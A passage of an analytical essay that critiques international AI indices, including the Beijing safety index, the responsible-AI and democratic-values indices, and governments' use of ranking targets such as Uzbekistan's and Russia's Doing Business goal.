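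Argentina's unit should probably not count. The team's source for it is an Argentine government page about new tools to fight cybercrime, and the unit's Spanish initials, UIAAS, stand for a unit for artificial intelligence *applied to* security. Both describe officials who use AI against criminals rather than officials who check whether AI systems are safe. Buying face-recognition software gives a police force more AI, and possibly more risk from AI, but doesn't make the force better able to test it.

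The error matters for Argentina's rank. If the unit earned full marks for the institutions pillar, it contributed 16.7 of the country's 27.9 points. Without those points, Argentina would have 11.2 and fall from 13th place to last. The team may have given the unit only partial credit, but even half would be worth more than 8 points, enough to move Argentina past about 20 other countries.

The team could have avoided this by defining a safety institution as a body that tests AI systems or researches their risks. That definition would still have left hard cases, such as the French agreement and the Chinese network.

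### Cybersecurity laws as AI safety laws

Zeng and colleagues surveyed 40 countries and found that 17 have at least one law or framework related to AI safety and nine have both. They name New Zealand as one of the nine, but their appendix lists no law for New Zealand and lists both a law and a framework for Singapore, so either the list of nine or the appendix is evidently wrong.

None of the 14 laws and bills in the appendix deals specifically with AI. Most concern cybersecurity or information security, as the team acknowledges. The American entry, for instance, is a 2015 Senate bill on sharing information about cyber threats, and Saudi Arabia's is its law against cybercrime. The entries for Australia and the United Kingdom are online safety acts, which are mainly about harmful content. The team also acknowledges that laws aimed at AI safety are scarce. It would have been more informative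 to record that almost every country had none.

The appendix to the Global Index for AI Safety doesn't list the European Union's AI Act for any member state. The Act was the only comprehensive AI law in force when the index appeared, having taken effect six months earlier, in August 2024. As a result, ten of the 13 EU countries in the ranking, including Denmark, Italy and Spain, appear to have no safety instrument of any kind. The AGILE Index, which the same team published five months later, gives EU members full marks for a comprehensive AI law because of the same Act.

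The frameworks are more closely related to safety capacity. The United Kingdom's entry is Inspect, software that its institute wrote for testing models. Singapore's is AI Verify, also a testing tool, and Japan's is a guide to evaluating AI safety. But New Zealand's guide to filling in an algorithm impact assessment counts in the same column, and it is much less demanding than software that runs tests.

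China's entry is the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from 2024. Its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has revised it twice since. The latest version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), contains a separate framework for managing risks from AI agents and discusses whether AI's development could escape human control. An existence indicator would give the first and latest versions the same score, whether or not any company had followed them.

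### Counting safety papers and patents

By the team's count, China had published 9,521 papers on AI safety by February 2025 (28.8 per cent of the total for the 40 countries) and the United States 9,319 (28.1 per cent). Germany came next with 1,816, followed by the United Kingdom with 1,772. Safety research made up the largest share of all AI papers in Singapore (9.1 per cent), Saudi Arabia (8.3 per cent) and the United Arab Emirates (7.7 per cent).

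The team found these papers using keywords from the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by an international panel of experts, and with help from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model. The team doesn't explain whether the model chose keywords, sorted papers or both. The 13 topics include alignment, control of AI agents and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards), but also privacy, bias and governance. Alignment and privacy were the most researched.

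This is better than Stanford's count, because the team separated the topics and could have scored alignment research separately. It used the total instead, so privacy papers count as much as alignment papers here too. "Alignment" is an awkward keyword, since computer scientists also use it for matching images, sentences or genetic sequences. A simple search would include those papers, though a good classifier would remove them.

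The AGILE Index illustrates how much the choice of keywords matters. In the 2024 edition, papers on AI governance made up 3 to 4 per cent of all AI papers in the 14 countries. In the 2025 edition, with more countries and new keywords, the share was 10.4 per cent for 2020 and rose to about 14 per cent in 2024. The amount of research done before the first edition can't have tripled afterwards, so most of the difference must come from how the team counted papers.

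Patents are an even weaker measure. The team searched patent data for terms such as "AI safety" and "AI security". This search might match a patent for a security camera that uses AI, but it would miss a method for testing models that a government institute releases for free. Researchers who want others to adopt a safety technique often have good reason not to patent it.

Even a perfect count of safety papers would not show how the research is used. Chinese scientists may well publish more of these papers than those of any other country, but we cannot infer from this how carefully Chinese companies test their products. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), citing Reuters, describes a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had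 published safety results that the researchers could match to a specific model, and only nine had them at or before launch. The companies may have run tests in private, and the article gives no comparable figure for American developers. The Global Index for AI Safety does not count published test results, so it would not change even if the share rose to 100 per cent.

### Signatures on declarations

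The team measures international participation by counting how many of ten meetings and statements each country took part in. The ten include the Bletchley Declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit, two statements on military AI, the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and three meetings of scientists from China and other countries. The United States took part in all ten, while Argentina, Denmark, Malaysia, Peru and Thailand took part in none.

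Taking part in the network's first meeting is modest evidence of capacity, because most of the countries there had a safety institute or were planning one. Signing a declaration is much weaker evidence, because it commits a government to very little and requires no staff or computers. It may show that ministers take the subject seriously, which could lead to more capacity later.

Some entries are not government acts. The Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety organised in 2023, is a single sentence that individual scientists, executives and other public figures signed. For ten of the 40 countries, including Belgium, Finland, Poland and Russia, it is the only item on the list. So the signatures of a few professors can give their country some credit for international cooperation on AI safety. Counting these signatures is legitimate, because the index has a separate dimension for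 academia and civil society, but they don't add to the government's ability to prevent harm.

The European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration as a body, but here too, Denmark, Belgium and other members that did not sign separately get no credit for it.

The count is also cumulative, so a government that signed everything in 2023 and 2024 and then left the network of safety institutes would keep its score.

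### Company grades and existential risk

The last pillar concerns risks that could threaten all of humanity. The team found no government with a strategy for them, so all 40 countries score zero on the part that makes up 60 per cent of the pillar. If the pillars count equally, every country missed out on 10 per cent of the total score. The finding is striking even without a score. The team doesn't explain what a strategy would have to contain, so a government that wants the points has little guidance. It is unclear, for example, whether the passages on losing control in China's latest framework would be enough.

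The other 40 per cent comes from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. The institute grades companies, and Zeng and colleagues assign each company's grade for existential safety to a country.

| Company | Country | Grade, 2024 | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | D+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | D− | D+ |
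| Google DeepMind | United Kingdom | D | D |
| Meta | United States | F | F |
| xAI | United States | F | F |
| Zhipu AI, now Z.ai | China | F | F |

The 2026 grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which also gives an F for existential safety to Alibaba, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral.

Only two countries can have gained points from the company grades. An F is presumably worth zero points, the same as having no graded company, so a country can't lose points because its companies are reckless. China therefore scores the same as Peru on this measure, and France would gain nothing if Mistral were included.

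The British result is particularly odd. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Zeng and colleagues count it as British in this pillar, but in the participation pillar they record no British involvement in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, which Google signed. If a D is worth 1 on the institute's scale, where the best grade is 4.3, DeepMind's grade adds about 1.6 points to the United Kingdom's total and could account for most of its 1.9-point lead over China.

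Company grades would be easier to interpret in a separate table from the national scores. They are worth including because developers do much of the world's safety testing and can fix or withdraw a dangerous model faster than any ministry. A country whose companies are careful is probably safer than one whose companies are not. But people everywhere use the same models, so a careful developer also benefits other countries. And a government that relies on a company's good conduct has no capacity of its own if the company changes course.

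### Diagnosis instead of a league table

Zeng and colleagues might answer much of this criticism by pointing to the safety index's purpose. They write that it "does not seek to categorize countries as either paragons or laggards", because no country can solve the problem alone. It is meant to help governments recognise their circumstances and deficiencies and learn from one another. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) similarly argues that the real value of the AGILE Index lies in revealing gaps, not in ranking countries.

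This defence is convincing for some of the material. The appendix to the safety index lists every institution, law and framework that the team found, with a link to each, so a reader can find out what Argentina's unit does. A government can also see from a blank beside its name which of these the team did not find.

The defence doesn't justify the total score. Diagnosis doesn't require combining cybersecurity, patents, signatures and an American company's grade into one number, reporting it to a decimal place and ranking countries by it. Italy scores 27.7, India 27.5 and Russia 27.4, and it is hard to see how a government could use those differences. Diagnosis also requires more accuracy than ranking does. A mistaken entry may move a country only a few places in a table, but it could lead a ministry to believe that the country already has a safety institute.

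Readers can also misidentify the reasons for a country's AGILE Index score. The World Economic Forum's article partly attributes the high scores of Singapore, the United Kingdom and South Korea to their use of regulatory sandboxes. The index's 2025 edition has no indicator for sandboxes, so they can't have raised those scores directly.

As of early December 2026, neither index appears to have a 2026 edition. The AGILE Index 2025 mostly uses data up to March 2025, and the safety index's data is a month older. Both therefore describe the first weeks after the repeal of Executive Order 14110, and anyone who cites them as evidence of China's or America's present position is relying on data more than a year and a half old.

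## Rights-based indices: the Global Index on Responsible AI and the AI and Democratic Values Index

The Beijing group's safety index gives countries credit for safety institutes and safety research. Two other indices measure whether governments protect people's rights when officials and companies use AI. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, publishes the Global Index on Responsible AI. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American research and advocacy organisation, publishes the AI and Democratic Values Index.

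Neither index rewards a country for having a large AI industry. CAIDP calls patents, publications and investment important for the AI economy but deliberately leaves them out. Researchers for both indices instead collect laws, strategies and other documents, and judge what each government has promised and done. The results differ greatly from those of a competitiveness index. Norway comes first in the Global Index on Responsible AI with 74.66 points out of 100. The United States, which leads the Stanford and Tortoise rankings, scores 53.34, slightly less than Colombia.

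### How the Global Index on Responsible AI works

The second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI came out in Cape Town on 8 July 2026, Financial Nigeria reported. It covers 135 countries and the period from November 2023 to September 2025. According to a press release republished by the EU-Africa Chamber, the Global Center hired one local expert in each country, and together they collected more than 68,000 data points, about 500 per country. The indicators are questions about each country, based on international commitments such as UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI.

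The index has three pillars:

- AI Policy covers laws, regulations and policies, and whether the government implements them.
- Civil Society Engagement covers the work of groups outside government.
- Enabling Conditions is the third pillar, which the press release names without describing.

The indicators also fall into five dimensions: AI use in public services, ethics and sustainability, inclusion and diversity, labour and skills, and trust and safety. The first edition, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024), grouped its themes under human rights, governance and capacities, so scores from the two editions are not directly comparable.

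For each topic, the experts look for a framework, which can be a law, policy, strategy or guideline, and for evidence that the government is putting it into practice, such as an institution, budget, standard, monitoring system or consultation. This is an improvement on indices that record only whether a document exists. A strategy that promises to test AI systems would count as a framework, and a laboratory that tests them as implementation. But a consultation can also count as implementation, even though holding one does not make a government better at finding dangerous systems.

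The press release does not give the weights. Countries in the Global North have frameworks on 11.1 topics on average, so the index must cover at least 12. If all topics count equally, AI safety and security makes up at most about 8.3 per cent of the frameworks score, and a smaller share of the total score.

Local experts can read documents in the national language and know which agencies matter. But two experts may judge equally vague strategies differently, and with one expert per country it is hard to tell whether a difference in scores comes from the countries or the experts.

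Some of the scores suggest that the index does not measure safety capacity. Singapore, which has a government-designated safety institute and its own testing software, scores 45.21, below Nigeria (45.93) and the Kyrgyz Republic (51.64). Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria's Progress* (2026) attributes Nigeria's recognition to its work on AI literacy and children's rights. Both justify a high score in an index of responsible AI, but neither shows whether anyone in Nigeria can test an advanced model.

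### What the 2026 edition found on safety

The Global Center found that AI safety and security is one of the fastest-growing areas of governance, and that much of that growth concerns technical safeguards. It argues that governments neglect human harms, citing credible evidence that governments had misused AI in 35 of the 135 countries and noting that only 49 countries had a framework on AI-facilitated misinformation and violence.

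The table shows how many countries have a framework on some of the topics in the index, according to the release on the EU-Africa Chamber's website.

| Topic | Share of countries with a framework |
|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | 58% |
| AI literacy | 53% |
| Children's rights | 41% |
| AI-facilitated misinformation and violence | 36% |
| Cultural and linguistic diversity | 35% |
| Labour protection | 29% |
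| Environmental effects | 27% |
| Disclosure of the government's own algorithms | 18% |

Misinformation and violence is near the middle of this list, so governments do not seem to neglect it more than other social topics. The release gives no figure for safety and security. Since transparency was the strongest indicator, the share for safety is probably no higher than 58 per cent, which would leave more than 50 countries without a framework on it. Rapid growth in a topic can reflect a very low starting point.

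The figure of 35 countries is probably too low, because local experts in repressive countries can find less published evidence and have more reason to fear reporting it. Kenya and Ghana, two of the three African countries where the Global Center highlights documented cases of unacceptable-risk AI, also have the third- and fourth-highest scores in Africa. Their openness may partly explain both the documented cases and the high scores.

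Most of the frameworks are weak. In the Global South, 78 per cent are non-binding. If each topic counts as one case, the average country there has about one binding framework out of 4.7, compared with more than six out of 11.1 in the Global North. The experts found evidence that only 55 per cent of active frameworks worldwide, and 45 per cent in the Global South, had been implemented. This weakness matters most for incident response, which depends on companies having a duty to report.

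### CAIDP's twelve questions

CAIDP's index is much simpler. Its researchers answer 12 questions about each country with yes, partly or no. In the first edition (2020), the totals are consistent with 1 point for yes, 0.5 for partly and 0 for no, so each question counts for a twelfth of the score. CAIDP then sorts the countries into five tiers.

The table compares the questions in the 2020 edition with the 2026 list in *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance*, a presentation by CAIDP's executive director (Rotenberg, 2026).

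| Question | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has the country endorsed the OECD AI Principles? | Same |
| 2 | Is it implementing them? | Same |
| 3 | Has it endorsed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights? | Same |
| 4 | Is it implementing the Declaration? | Same |
| 5 | Can the public take part meaningfully in making AI policy? | Same |
| 6 | Are AI policy documents readily available? | Same |
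| 7 | Is there an independent agency or mechanism for AI oversight? | Independent AI agency |
| 8 | Does national AI policy include goals such as fairness and accountability? | Public participation, as in question 5 |
| 9 | Does the law give people a right to algorithmic transparency? | Same |
| 10 | Has the country supported the Universal Guidelines for AI? | Endorsed the Council of Europe's AI treaty |
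| 11 | Has it supported the Social Contract for AI? | Implementing UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics |
| 12 | Has its data protection agency sponsored two international resolutions on AI? | Endorsed AI privacy guidance |

The second mention of public participation in the 2026 list is probably a slip for the older question about goals.

None of the questions concerns testing AI models or reporting and investigating incidents. The oversight question comes closest, but CAIDP had in mind bodies such as data protection agencies, human rights commissions and AI ethics commissions. Such bodies can protect people from unfair decisions without employing anyone who could evaluate an advanced model. By contrast, in a self-assessment worksheet for its AI Policy Toolkit, the OECD (2026) asks governments whether they have mechanisms to identify AI systems that pose national security risks. A yes-or-no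 index could easily include a similar question.

The first edition addressed loss of control indirectly. In a foreword, the former Massachusetts governor Michael Dukakis linked the Universal Guidelines, a set of principles from civil society groups and experts, to the idea that if people cannot keep control of an AI system, "it may be necessary to pull the plug". Question 10 scored countries on their support for the guidelines. Thirteen of the 30 countries got half a point, and none got a full point. By 2026 the treaty had replaced the guidelines on the list. CAIDP still cares about the subject, and *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index* (Yoder and Randolph, 2025) calls for human oversight of AI that includes a termination obligation, meaning a duty to shut down a system. However, a country would gain no points directly for adopting such an obligation.

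Several questions measure commitments or general conditions. For question 4, CAIDP has followed Freedom House's ratings of countries as free, partly free or not free, which are not about AI. In the same edition, it gave Canada, France, Japan and South Korea top marks for implementing the OECD principles and noted that these countries had been central to developing and implementing them, although helping to develop the principles is weak evidence of following them.

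CAIDP also campaigns for some of what it scores. It helped shape the Council of Europe treaty and mobilised support for it, and endorsing the treaty now accounts for a twelfth of the score. In 2020, countries could gain points for supporting the Social Contract for AI, a document from the Boston Global Forum. Dukakis had founded both the forum and the institute that published the index. Part of the score therefore measures agreement with CAIDP's own programme. Advocacy groups can still produce honest rankings, and CAIDP publishes its questions and thousands of citations.

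The 2026 edition of the AI and Democratic Values Index covers 90 countries. Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom are in the top tier. Canada is in that tier even though its main AI bill failed to pass and CAIDP still recommends that it ensure independent oversight of AI systems.

The United States fell to the third tier. Rotenberg attributes the downgrade to changes in American policy, including the end of AI safety research programmes at federal agencies, the repeal of the Biden order and withdrawal from international organisations. None of the 12 questions covers research programmes, so ending them could have lowered the score only through a broader judgement, such as whether the country implements the OECD principles. *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index* (Whitford, 2026) suggests that state laws may have kept the country from falling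 further.

### What "safety" should cover

The Global Center's complaint about technical safeguards is part of a wider disagreement over what to measure. Some want to know whether people can avoid, discover and challenge the harm AI already does, while others want to know whether anyone can tell that a powerful system is dangerous before it causes a disaster.

The case for starting with present harm is strong. Misuse in 35 countries is documented, while the worst outcomes of advanced AI are still predictions. Technical testing also does little against a government that intends the harm. A face-recognition system that passes its accuracy tests is more useful to police who want to identify protesters than one that fails. *AI Amplified Democratic Backsliding*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, makes the related point that risk evaluations tend to focus on companies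 and models and miss how AI affects a country's whole political system.

But most rights-based protections work only after someone has made a decision that another person can challenge. A right to an explanation helps someone whose loan application an algorithm has rejected. It would be of little use if a model helped someone start an epidemic, because the victims would have no decision to appeal and the harm would be irreversible. This is why the Future of Life Institute concentrates on large-scale risks when it grades AI companies, and why the Beijing group's *Global Index for AI Safety* has a pillar for existential risk. A country could get full marks on all 12 CAIDP questions without employing anyone able to recognise a model that could help start an epidemic.

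The Global Center's figures show that frameworks on technical safety are multiplying, but not that these took money or staff from the protection of workers or children. The figures therefore do not settle whether governments pay too much attention to technical safety. More frameworks also do not necessarily mean more capacity. A guideline for agencies to use "robust and secure" AI counts as technical governance even if nobody can check robustness. Governments may therefore be writing a great deal about technical safety without being able to test much.

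The institutions a country needs also depend on who is likely to cause the harm. AI safety institutes usually belong to governments and test companies' models, so they are poorly placed to investigate the police or the welfare office. That work requires independent regulators, courts and disclosure rules. Mass surveillance is surely a serious harm from AI systems, so a full measure of safety capacity would have to include a country's ability to stop its own government from causing such harm. The rights-based indices come closer to measuring this ability than the other indices do.

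The two sides should find it easiest to agree on incident response, yet CAIDP's index has no question about it. A duty to report failures and an office able to investigate them would help both a family wrongly cut off from benefits and a city whose power grid an AI agent had disrupted.

In its 2026 report, Stanford HAI divides responsible AI into three layers: fairness, privacy and transparency; security, safety and robustness; and governance and enforcement. Keeping them separate seems right, because strengths in one layer, such as a good privacy law or a good laboratory, cannot make up for failures in another, such as an untested model or unlawful surveillance.

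### The United Kingdom by both standards

The United Kingdom does well by both rights and safety standards. It is seventh in the Global Index on Responsible AI, in CAIDP's top tier, and second in the Beijing safety index. But the reasons are quite different, and each standard leaves out facts that are important under the other.

Someone interested in rights would look at how British authorities use AI. When school exams were cancelled because of the pandemic in 2020, the government estimated results with an algorithm that lowered the grades of nearly 40 per cent of students. The calculation relied partly on each school's past results, which disadvantaged bright students at weaker schools. London's police also began using live facial recognition that year. Tests for dangerous capabilities would have missed the exam problem because the algorithm had none.

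CAIDP described both cases in its 2020 report but still gave the United Kingdom full marks for algorithmic transparency, so even the scores in a rights-based index can fail to reflect the problems it is meant to reveal. CAIDP gave the same marks to every country covered by the relevant European data protection rules, and left the question of whether people could actually use the right for a later edition.

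Someone interested in dangerous models would look first at Britain's AI Security Institute. Rotenberg names it, under its old name, among the country's strengths, but none of the index's questions cover such a body. The table shows how three hypothetical changes would affect the British score.

| Change | AI and Democratic Values Index | *Global Index for AI Safety* |
|---|---|---|
| The government closes the AI Security Institute | Probably none | Loss of up to 16.7 points out of 100 |
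| Parliament abolishes the right to algorithmic transparency | Loss of up to 1 point out of 12 | None |
| Police start using facial recognition at protests | None, unless it changes a broader judgement, such as the Freedom House rating | None |

In the Global Index on Responsible AI, closing the institute might remove some evidence of implementation on one topic.

If a British minister closed the institute and spent the money on an independent regulator for automated decisions, Britain would probably stay in CAIDP's top tier, and people with complaints like those of the 2020 students could take them to the regulator. But Britain's rank in the Beijing index would probably fall, and the government would lose its main means of finding out whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon.

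## How rankings influence government targets

Most AI rankings would not change if Britain closed its AI Security Institute. This omission matters for policy only if governments act on their ranks. Many governments cite their ranks, and several have made a particular rank an official target. There is much less evidence that any government has changed its spending or laws because of an AI ranking.

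### Ministers citing their ranks

Ministers often present a good rank as proof that their policies work. Egypt rose from 65th to 51st in the 2025 edition of the Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index. The communications minister, Amr Talaat, said the rise reflected the success of Egypt's efforts to use AI to serve society, according to Egypt Today's *Egypt tops Africa in Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index 2025*. The ministry also highlighted Egypt's perfect score on the Policy Capacity pillar and first place in the Arab world on Resilience.

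The rise is weaker evidence than the minister suggested, because Oxford Insights redesigned the index between the two editions. Egypt's figures also seem to come from the faulty December 2025 results. In the corrected report by Iida and colleagues, Uruguay is 55th with 58.47 points, so the 57.5 points Egypt announced would not be enough for 51st place.

Saudi Arabia ranked first in the Middle East and North Africa in the same edition. Abdullah Al-Khodairi, an official at the Saudi Data and AI Authority, attributed the country's progress to a "deliberate whole-of-government approach" and its national strategy in Arab News' *Saudi Arabia emerges as regional leader in govt AI services* (2025). Malaysia's digital minister told parliament that the country ranked 26th in Stanford's ranking and 24th in the Oxford Insights index. The Sun's *Malaysia aims for regional AI leadership with 2026-2030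 action plan* reports that the government's action plan is partly meant to improve these ranks.

A government can also choose the index that suits it. Daily Sabah reported that Turkey's vice president said the country had climbed from 44th in 2021 to 34th by the end of 2024 in "global AI indices". TURKSAM's *Türkiye unveils its artificial intelligence roadmap* gives the same figures for Tortoise's Global AI Index. Turkey ranked 53rd in the Oxford Insights index for 2025.

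Such statements show that ministers value a good rank, but not that the ranking influenced any decision, because a minister would welcome a good result either way.

### Ranks as official targets

Some governments have gone further and written a rank into a national strategy.

| Country | Strategy | Target | What the rank refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uzbekistan | 2024 | 75th by 2026, 65th by 2028, 50th by 2030 | Government AI Readiness Index |
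| Thailand | 2022–2027 | Top 50 by 2025 | Government AI Readiness Index |
| Turkey | 2021–2025 | Top 20 by 2025 | "International AI indices" |
| Vietnam | 2021 | Top 60 by 2025, top 50 by 2030 | AI research, development and application |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | Top 15 by 2030 | AI in general |

The Uzbek target is the most precise. It comes from a presidential resolution of October 2024, *On the approval of the Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, which lists the rank as the last of ten targets. The others include the value of AI products, the number of AI laboratories and the number of professors with AI degrees. None concerns testing AI systems for danger, responding to incidents or researching alignment.

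The resolution also addresses some risks. It orders officials to draft ethical rules and data protection requirements, and it requires a new state centre to carry out an "expert evaluation" of information systems that use AI. It makes the digital technologies minister personally accountable for carrying out the whole resolution, including a numerical target for the ranking, but it sets no target for how many systems the centre evaluates or how well.

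Uzbekistan passed its first two rank targets early. It was 87th when the president signed the resolution. In 2025 the president's website reported that the country had risen 17 places within a year, which would put it 70th, and attributed the rise to the strategy and the new centre. The centre can hardly have contributed, because the action plan scheduled its founding documents for March 2025, after the 2024 edition of the index came out. By August 2026 Uzbekistan was 62nd, already above its target for 2028.

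Thailand met its target even faster. Its plan aimed to move the country from 59th place in 2021 into the top 50 by 2025, according to The Investor's *Thailand accelerates implementation of national AI strategy*. Thailand had already reached 31st in 2022, and it stayed in the top 50 when it fell to 37th in 2023, according to Bangkok Post's *Seminar highlights country's AI progress*. Either ministries in both countries worked very fast, or ranks are much easier to move than the planners assumed. A Thai government page, BDE's *Deep Dive into Thailand’s AI Readiness*, still lists the top 50 as one of the plan's measurable targets.

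The Turkish government's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2021-2025* (2021) made a top-20 place in AI rankings one of seven high-level objectives, alongside employing 50,000 people in AI and raising AI's contribution to GDP to 5 per cent. Turkey missed the top 20 by a wide margin. The strategy expired without President Erdoğan giving a final account of whether Turkey had reached its main targets, according to Turkish Minute. The government seems to have faced few consequences for missing the ranking target. Its next plan again aims for the top 20, this time of the world's "AI ecosystems", as TURKSAM reports.

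Targets that name no index are even harder to check. The Government of Vietnam's *National strategy for research, development and application of Artificial Intelligence to 2030* aimed for the top five in ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, by 2025 and the top four by 2030, as The Star's *Vietnam looks to become AI hub in Asean by 2030* (2021) reported. A newer strategy raises the goal to the top three, according to VNA's *Vietnam targets top-three ASEAN ranking in AI by 2030* (2026). SDAIA's *National Strategy for Data & AI* (2020) sets out Saudi Arabia's long-term ambition to become a leading economy in using and exporting data and AI. CXO Insight Middle East gives the goal as the top 15 by 2030.

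AI rankings may not be the only reason governments set such targets. Uzbekistan also wants to be among the top 30 countries in the United Nations' E-Government Development Index, according to the President of Uzbekistan's *Artificial intelligence and digitalization priorities reviewed* (2026). A government that sets rank targets in many fields would probably have set some target for AI even without an AI ranking, so the ranking mainly determines what the target measures.

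### Evidence of changes in spending

Uzbekistan also provides the best evidence that a ranking can influence what officials do. A booklet by the Government of Uzbekistan (2025) devotes a chapter to the Oxford Insights index before it sets out the national strategy. The chapter reports that 80 per cent of the indicators in the index's technology pillar are problematic for the country and "require urgent action". When discussing foreign experience, the booklet prints each country's rank under its name. The index therefore helped officials identify problems and choose which countries to learn from.

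The 2024 resolution includes a separate task to improve Uzbekistan's position in international AI rankings. It required two state research bodies to have foreign experts analyse the situation by May 2025 and to send proposals to the cabinet by September. The government assigned people and deadlines to the ranking itself, which goes further than citing a rank or setting a target.

It is less clear whether the ranking affected spending. The resolution provided an interest-free loan of 50 million dollars for AI development. The President of Uzbekistan's *Priority tasks defined for the development of the artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2026) restates the top-50 goal, then reports 24 million dollars' worth of computing infrastructure in operation and a proposal to spend 70 million more. But a government that wants an AI industry would buy computers anyway, and the same page gives demand as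 a reason to buy more, since users took up 90 per cent of the new cluster's capacity within a month.

Uzbekistan's scores also give some reason to doubt that it funded the computing cluster only to raise its rank. In the 2023 edition it scored only 24.80 for its technology sector but 57.49 for data and infrastructure, the pillar where a cluster most naturally belongs. A government that cared only about its rank might have spent the money on its weakest pillar. The proposals due in September 2025 would be better evidence. If they recommended a law or a purchase because the index counts it, the ranking would have a documented effect on policy.

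### Jamaica's strategy and the value of a document

Jamaica rose from 122nd place in 2024 to 99th in 2025, the highest rank in the Caribbean. Iida and colleagues write that it "strengthened its AI readiness with the publication of a new AI strategy". Jamaica was the third Caribbean country to publish one, after the Dominican Republic and Cuba.

How much a strategy was worth is easier to estimate for the older version of the index, which had three equally weighted pillars. One of the four dimensions in the government pillar was "vision", which seems to have depended on whether the country had an AI strategy. If the dimensions counted equally, a strategy was worth

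100 × 1/3 × 1/4 = 8.3 points

Publishing an AI strategy earned enough points to move a country many places in the middle of the table. In the 2023 edition, only 4.6 points separated Uzbekistan in 87th place from Belarus in 107th, so a country with Belarus's score and no strategy could have gained at least 20 places by publishing one. Uzbekistan's strategy included a target for its rank, and publishing the strategy may have earned some of the points that helped to meet that target. Similarly, Thailand rose 28 places in the year its plan began.

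In the 2025 edition, strategies are one part of a pillar that makes up 10% of the score, so a strategy alone probably adds less to a country's score than before. Jamaica does much better on the new Resilience pillar than it does overall, so that pillar may have helped it as much as its strategy did.

Jamaica's case shows what a government with a rank target could learn from the index, though nothing suggests that Jamaica wrote its strategy to climb the ranking. Writing a strategy takes a few officials some months. By comparison, the United Kingdom announced 100 million pounds in 2023 for the taskforce that became its safety institute. The index's 2025 edition gives the same weight to the pillar that includes strategies and the one that includes safety institutes.

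### Doing Business

The World Bank's Doing Business ranking is a much better documented case of governments trying to improve their position on an indicator. Until 2020, the Bank ranked about 190 countries by how easy their rules made it to start and run a company. In May 2012, President Vladimir Putin signed a decree ordering his government to raise Russia from 120th place to 50th by 2015 and 20th by 2018. Russia ranked 28th in the final edition.

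Russia changed some of its rules, so the ranking probably influenced law as well as speeches. But the Bank assessed only Moscow and St Petersburg, so reforms in those two cities could raise the whole country's rank even if nothing changed for businesses elsewhere.

The competition also put pressure on the people who produced the figures. The Bank ended Doing Business in September 2021, after reviews found irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions. WilmerHale, the law firm the Bank hired to investigate, reported that staff had altered China's data under pressure from senior managers. China ranked 78th in the 2018 edition instead of 85th.

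Flawed data can also spread from one index to another. Erkkilä found that the consultancy Oliver Wyman used Doing Business data in its Global Cities AI Readiness Index, launched in 2019, to assess how well cities' governments supported AI, so any error in a country's Doing Business figures could affect its cities' AI scores.

Doing Business is only partly comparable to AI rankings. It came from an institution that lends to governments, and many of its indicators described rules that a ministry could change quickly. Countries need longer to produce patents or AI researchers. The comparison works best for existence indicators, such as whether a country has a strategy or a safety institute, because a government can satisfy these by signing a document.

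### What rankings encourage governments to do

Indices may also influence policy by spreading ideas about what a good AI policy looks like. Erkkilä, a political scientist at the University of Helsinki, calls such an idea a policy script, meaning an organisation's definition of a problem combined with steps for solving it.

Erkkilä examined the concepts and data sources of three AI indices and four general ones, which measured competitiveness, innovation, talent and human capital. The AI indices closely resembled the older, general ones. Only three of the 42 indicators in the Oxford Insights index at the time were specific to AI: whether a country had an AI strategy, how many AI companies worth over a billion dollars it had, and how many AI papers its researchers published. The Global Cities AI Readiness Index had no AI-specific indicators.

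Erkkilä attributes this partly to index builders reusing data. Three of the general indices took 87 per cent of their data from the same ten organisations. An index built from competitiveness data tends to lead to advice on competitiveness, such as attracting skilled workers, opening up data and supporting innovative companies. Regulation and ethics do not fit easily into such advice, so they receive less attention even when publishers describe AI as a revolution.

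In 2020 Oxford Insights tested a separate index of responsible AI use in 34 countries. The United States and the United Kingdom, which were among the leaders in its main ranking, did poorly. The company left these results out of the main ranking, explaining that many of the relevant conditions were hard to quantify and that worldwide data were scarce. These difficulties are real, but a government that looked only at the main ranking would have seen two countries to imitate and no sign that they did poorly on responsible use.

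Erkkilä's study is good evidence of what indices recommend, but it can't show how often governments follow the advice, because it analyses the indices and their reports, not decisions inside ministries.

Chatham House wrote in 2023 that rising in the rankings had become "a matter of policy" for many states and that some indices actively encourage a race. It argued that a government in a race might ignore ethical principles to gain an urgent advantage, or might keep them only as a way to get ahead.

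The national targets above support the claim that rank has become a matter of policy. Al-Khodairi also seems to present ethics as a way to get ahead, describing trust, transparency and social value as "core enablers of AI adoption". However, none of these cases shows a government removing a safeguard to improve its rank.

Chatham House also doubts that the indices identify which countries are ahead. Some count a leading research university and a small start-up as one "AI player" each, and others rely on skills that LinkedIn users claim to have. Chatham House suggests looking instead at press freedom, the rule of law and education outside science and technology. These measures would make rankings depend less on size, but they would not show whether a country can test an AI model.

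### Rankings and the turn away from safety

Governments that follow rankings may neglect safety if the rankings leave it out. Uzbekistan's ten targets are consistent with this, since none covers testing AI models and the index it chose gave no credit for such testing in 2024. But apart from the ranking target, they mostly concern industry, data and training, so safety may be missing simply because the government's aims were economic.

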